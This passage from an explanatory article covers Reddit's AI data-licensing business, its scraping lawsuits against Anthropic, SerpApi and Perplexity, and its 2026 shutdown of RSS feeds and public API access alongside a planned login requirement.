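Other revenue grew by 35% in a year, but advertising grew faster, so licensing probably makes up a smaller share of Reddit's income than it did in 2025. Quarterly advertising revenue rose by almost $300 million over that year, while other quarterly revenue rose by about $12 million.

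Licensing still affects Reddit's larger business, because a chatbot or search engine that answers from Reddit's posts can save people a visit to the site. By the third quarter of 2026, visits from search engines had fallen "meaningfully", and Reddit told shareholders that its daily audience of 130 million could shrink by a low-double-digit percentage before the end of the year. Google pays Reddit for data, sends it much of its traffic and competes with it for readers. Reddit reportedly reopened talks with Google in 2025 to get more money and more visitors. By July 2026 it was considering cutting Google off, according to *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026).

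### What Reddit owns and what it sells

Reddit does not own the posts it licenses. Under its terms, users keep "any ownership rights you have in Your content", as Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) points out. The licence that users grant in the user agreement allows Reddit to make agreements with Google and OpenAI.

Reddit's licence to its users' posts is non-exclusive, so a user could give an AI company permission to train on their r/MachineLearning comments without asking Reddit. Under American law, generally only a copyright owner or someone with an exclusive licence can sue for infringement. This means Reddit cannot bring an ordinary copyright case against a company that copies its users' posts without permission, even though it can sell that permission.

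Unlike any individual user, Reddit can offer access to the whole collection, including whatever people wrote in the past minute. That access is worth paying for only if the same text is hard to get for free. In both of its lawsuits, Reddit seeks to stop unpaid collection on legal grounds other than copyright infringement.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, in San Francisco Superior Court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots had copied posts to train Claude in breach of Reddit's user agreement. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) lists five claims, all under California law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, unfair competition, trespass to chattels (interference with property, in this case Reddit's servers) and interference with Reddit's contracts with users, to whom it had made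 promises about privacy.

The privacy claim resembles Reddit's earlier complaint about Pushshift, which kept posts after users deleted them. A company that collects posts without an agreement has no duty to Reddit to remove them later.

On 3 July 2025 Anthropic moved the case to federal court. It argued that the "essence" of the complaint was unauthorised use of Reddit's text, and that the federal Copyright Act therefore overrode the state claims. If the argument had succeeded, Reddit would have had trouble bringing a copyright claim over posts it did not own, and Anthropic could have relied on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Fair use had already helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, but it is no defence to breach of contract.

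Judge Trina Thompson applied a two-part test, under which the Copyright Act overrides a state claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the right claimed is equivalent to one that copyright already gives. She found that Reddit's content probably met the first condition. The claims did not meet the second because, besides copying, each depended on breaking restrictions on access, burdening servers, interfering with privacy promises or making false statements to Reddit.

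The case had been in federal court for almost nine months when Thompson signed the order returning it to San Francisco Superior Court on 28 March 2026. The federal court entered the order two days later. Rijo's account appeared in September, which makes the ruling look more recent than it is.

The order decided where the case would be heard. It also says that the court "finds" Anthropic bound by the user agreement, but Thompson was relying on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. Anthropic's lawyer described the contract claim as "an allegation of a bargain". At the hearing, the lawyer agreed with Thompson that the agreement allows bots on the site but not scraping.

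That concession leaves Anthropic little to argue about what the agreement means, but the company can still deny having accepted it. People agree to Reddit's terms when they open an account, but a bot that reads public pages doesn't click on anything. American courts are more reluctant to enforce terms that a visitor never actively accepted.

### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit's second suit, filed in federal court in New York in October 2025, concerns Reddit text that other companies collected from Google. Three defendants (SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy) gather search results automatically. The fourth is Perplexity, whose "answer engine" searches the web and writes a reply with links to its sources.

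According to the complaint, the three collectors knew that Reddit blocked scrapers, so they took its text from Google's results pages. They allegedly hid their identities and locations and disguised their programs as ordinary users, which let them open almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025, or nearly 2,500 pages a second.

The suit relies on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted work. Anyone injured by the bypassing may sue, whether or not they own the copyright, which makes the section useful to a company in Reddit's position. But the barriers in this case belong to Google, which is not a party.

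Perplexity answered in a public Reddit post that it summarised and cited Reddit discussions but did not train models on them, and that a licence for training data therefore made no sense for it. Techdirt adds that the models Perplexity has released were modified versions of other companies' open models.

Mike Masnick, the author of the Techdirt article, thinks the suit would damage the open web. Search engines, archives and many smaller tools depend on automatically reading other people's web pages. If imitating a human visitor counts as breaking a digital lock, a website could use copyright law to stop these tools from reading public pages, even when it does not own the content. Masnick also argues that Perplexity is being sued for finding a Reddit post and linking to it, as a search engine does.

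His point about ownership is weaker than it looks, given who may sue under this section. The objection about locks is more serious. Google's defences keep bots away from its results, but any person can read the Reddit posts shown there for free, so it is debatable whether the defences control access to the posts at all. But disguising billions of automated requests is quite different from ordinary linking, and a court could rule against it without threatening a search engine that identifies its crawler.

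A federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The ruling came on a Friday, apparently 31 July 2026, since MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported it the following Monday. At this stage a judge assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so Reddit still has to prove what the companies did.

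### The limits announced in September 2026

While the lawsuits continued, Reddit tightened access to its site. In November 2025 it stopped letting developers create their own API credentials and required them to apply for approval, according to Molehill, a site that publishes automation tutorials. By June 2026 it was limiting how often programs could fetch its RSS feeds, which list new posts and can be read without logging in.

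In August Reddit said that third-party apps would have to move to its Developer Platform (Devvit), where it hosts and supervises them. It still promised to "continue to support limited public API access", and a Reddit engineer told developers that the change "honestly won't happen this year". On 30 September the company replaced these assurances with a timetable. *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) sets it out in full.

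| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2026 | Reddit stops taking new requests for public API access |
| 13 November 2026 | RSS feeds end |
| 30 November 2026 | Last day to register for payments towards moving an app |
| 12 January 2027 | Reddit starts cutting off apps that have not registered or responded to it |
| March 2027 | All remaining public API access ends |

Only Reddit's RSS feeds stopped in November, though some reports say the API ended then. Reddit's own notice, reprinted in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*, gives March 2027 as the end date for the API. The feeds closed on schedule, according to Downes (2026), who wrote in *Reddit Blamed Scrapers for Killing RSS* on 13 November that Reddit was shutting them down that day.

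Reddit said that RSS had become "a common surface for large-scale scraping and automated abuse". *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Jeff Johnson, a software developer, who asked why the company did not simply lower its existing limits. A likely reason is that large scrapers spread their requests over many addresses, so a lower limit for each address would inconvenience people with feed readers first. Closing the API also hinders scraping, because it ends a free allowance that was large enough for bulk copying.

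Researchers lose the same route, although Reddit promised them continued free access in 2023. Rijo reports that they must now move to the Developer Platform or hold a paid agreement. The Developer Platform is for running apps inside Reddit, so it is poorly suited to studies that need posts from thousands of subreddits, such as the one that collected moderators' blackout notices. Archives such as Arctic Shift, which was built through the official API, can keep their old files but will need another way to add new posts.

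Fischer puts Reddit's total at more than 27 billion posts and comments, compared with about 17 billion at the end of 2023. If the two counts are comparable, more than a third of Reddit's posts and comments date from the past three years. A researcher who has only the older Pushshift files cannot study how people on r/MachineLearning discussed any of the models released since then.

Moderators who used RSS for alerts can switch to Discord Relay, an app that sends notices to Discord and Slack, but the feeds have no replacement for anyone who follows a forum they do not moderate. A moderator quoted by Constantin replied that RSS was the only way they learned of new posts in Reddit's forum for moderators. Johnson, who planned to leave Reddit and close the support forum he ran there, found it absurd that the company was recommending a competing social network.

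Moderators' own bots have to move as well. More than 14,000 apps and bots had registered by the end of September. Reddit offered $1,000 for each eligible app that completed the move, but the $1 million fund can pay for only 1,000, about 7% of those registered. The other developers, many of them volunteers, will have to do the work without that payment and may have to rewrite code that has run for years.

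Reddit is also restricting AutoModerator. New forums, and those that have never used it, must use Reddit's newer tools instead to remove, filter or approve posts. r/MachineLearning has used AutoModerator to open its question threads, so it probably keeps these functions. Any other bots its moderators run through the API face the same deadlines as everyone else's. None of the developers, moderators or other users quoted in coverage of the new limits spoke as a member of r/MachineLearning.

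### Requiring readers to log in

On 29 October 2026 Huffman announced that Reddit would become a "primarily logged-in" site. For two decades almost anyone had been able to read it without an account. *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that 76.8 million of the 130.3 million daily visitors in the third quarter, or 59%, were logged out.

Reddit planned to start testing the login requirement outside the United States before the end of the year. It had set no date for applying it everywhere, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). The front page is to stay open, and people who arrive from a search engine or shared link should still see the page they came for. Users worried that they would see a login screen whenever they looked up a single answer. Huffman replied that such visitors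 "aren't the primary target".

He gave both scraping and advertising as reasons. The company says most unauthorised data collection happens on pages that do not require a login. Logged-in users are about five times as active as logged-out users, and Reddit can match advertisements to their interests. Its app and logged-in users already bring in more than 80% of the money it makes from its audience.

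Downes points to these advertising figures and says scraping is "almost certainly not the real reason" for closing the feeds. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, writes that two of Huffman's three reasons for the login plan (a better experience for users, more advertising income and less scraping) "seem believable", and adds that Reddit will not compensate the people who wrote the posts. Advertising is the likelier main motive, given the size of that business. But a login requirement would serve both advertising and the effort to stop scraping, and Reddit would have an interest in stopping scrapers even if it sold no licences.

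Requiring a login would also help Reddit in court. A company that collected posts through registered accounts would have accepted the user agreement, so it could hardly claim, as Anthropic still can, that it never agreed to it. The exception for visitors from search engines is harder to protect. A scraper that convincingly imitates someone clicking on a Google result could still collect posts one at a time without an account.
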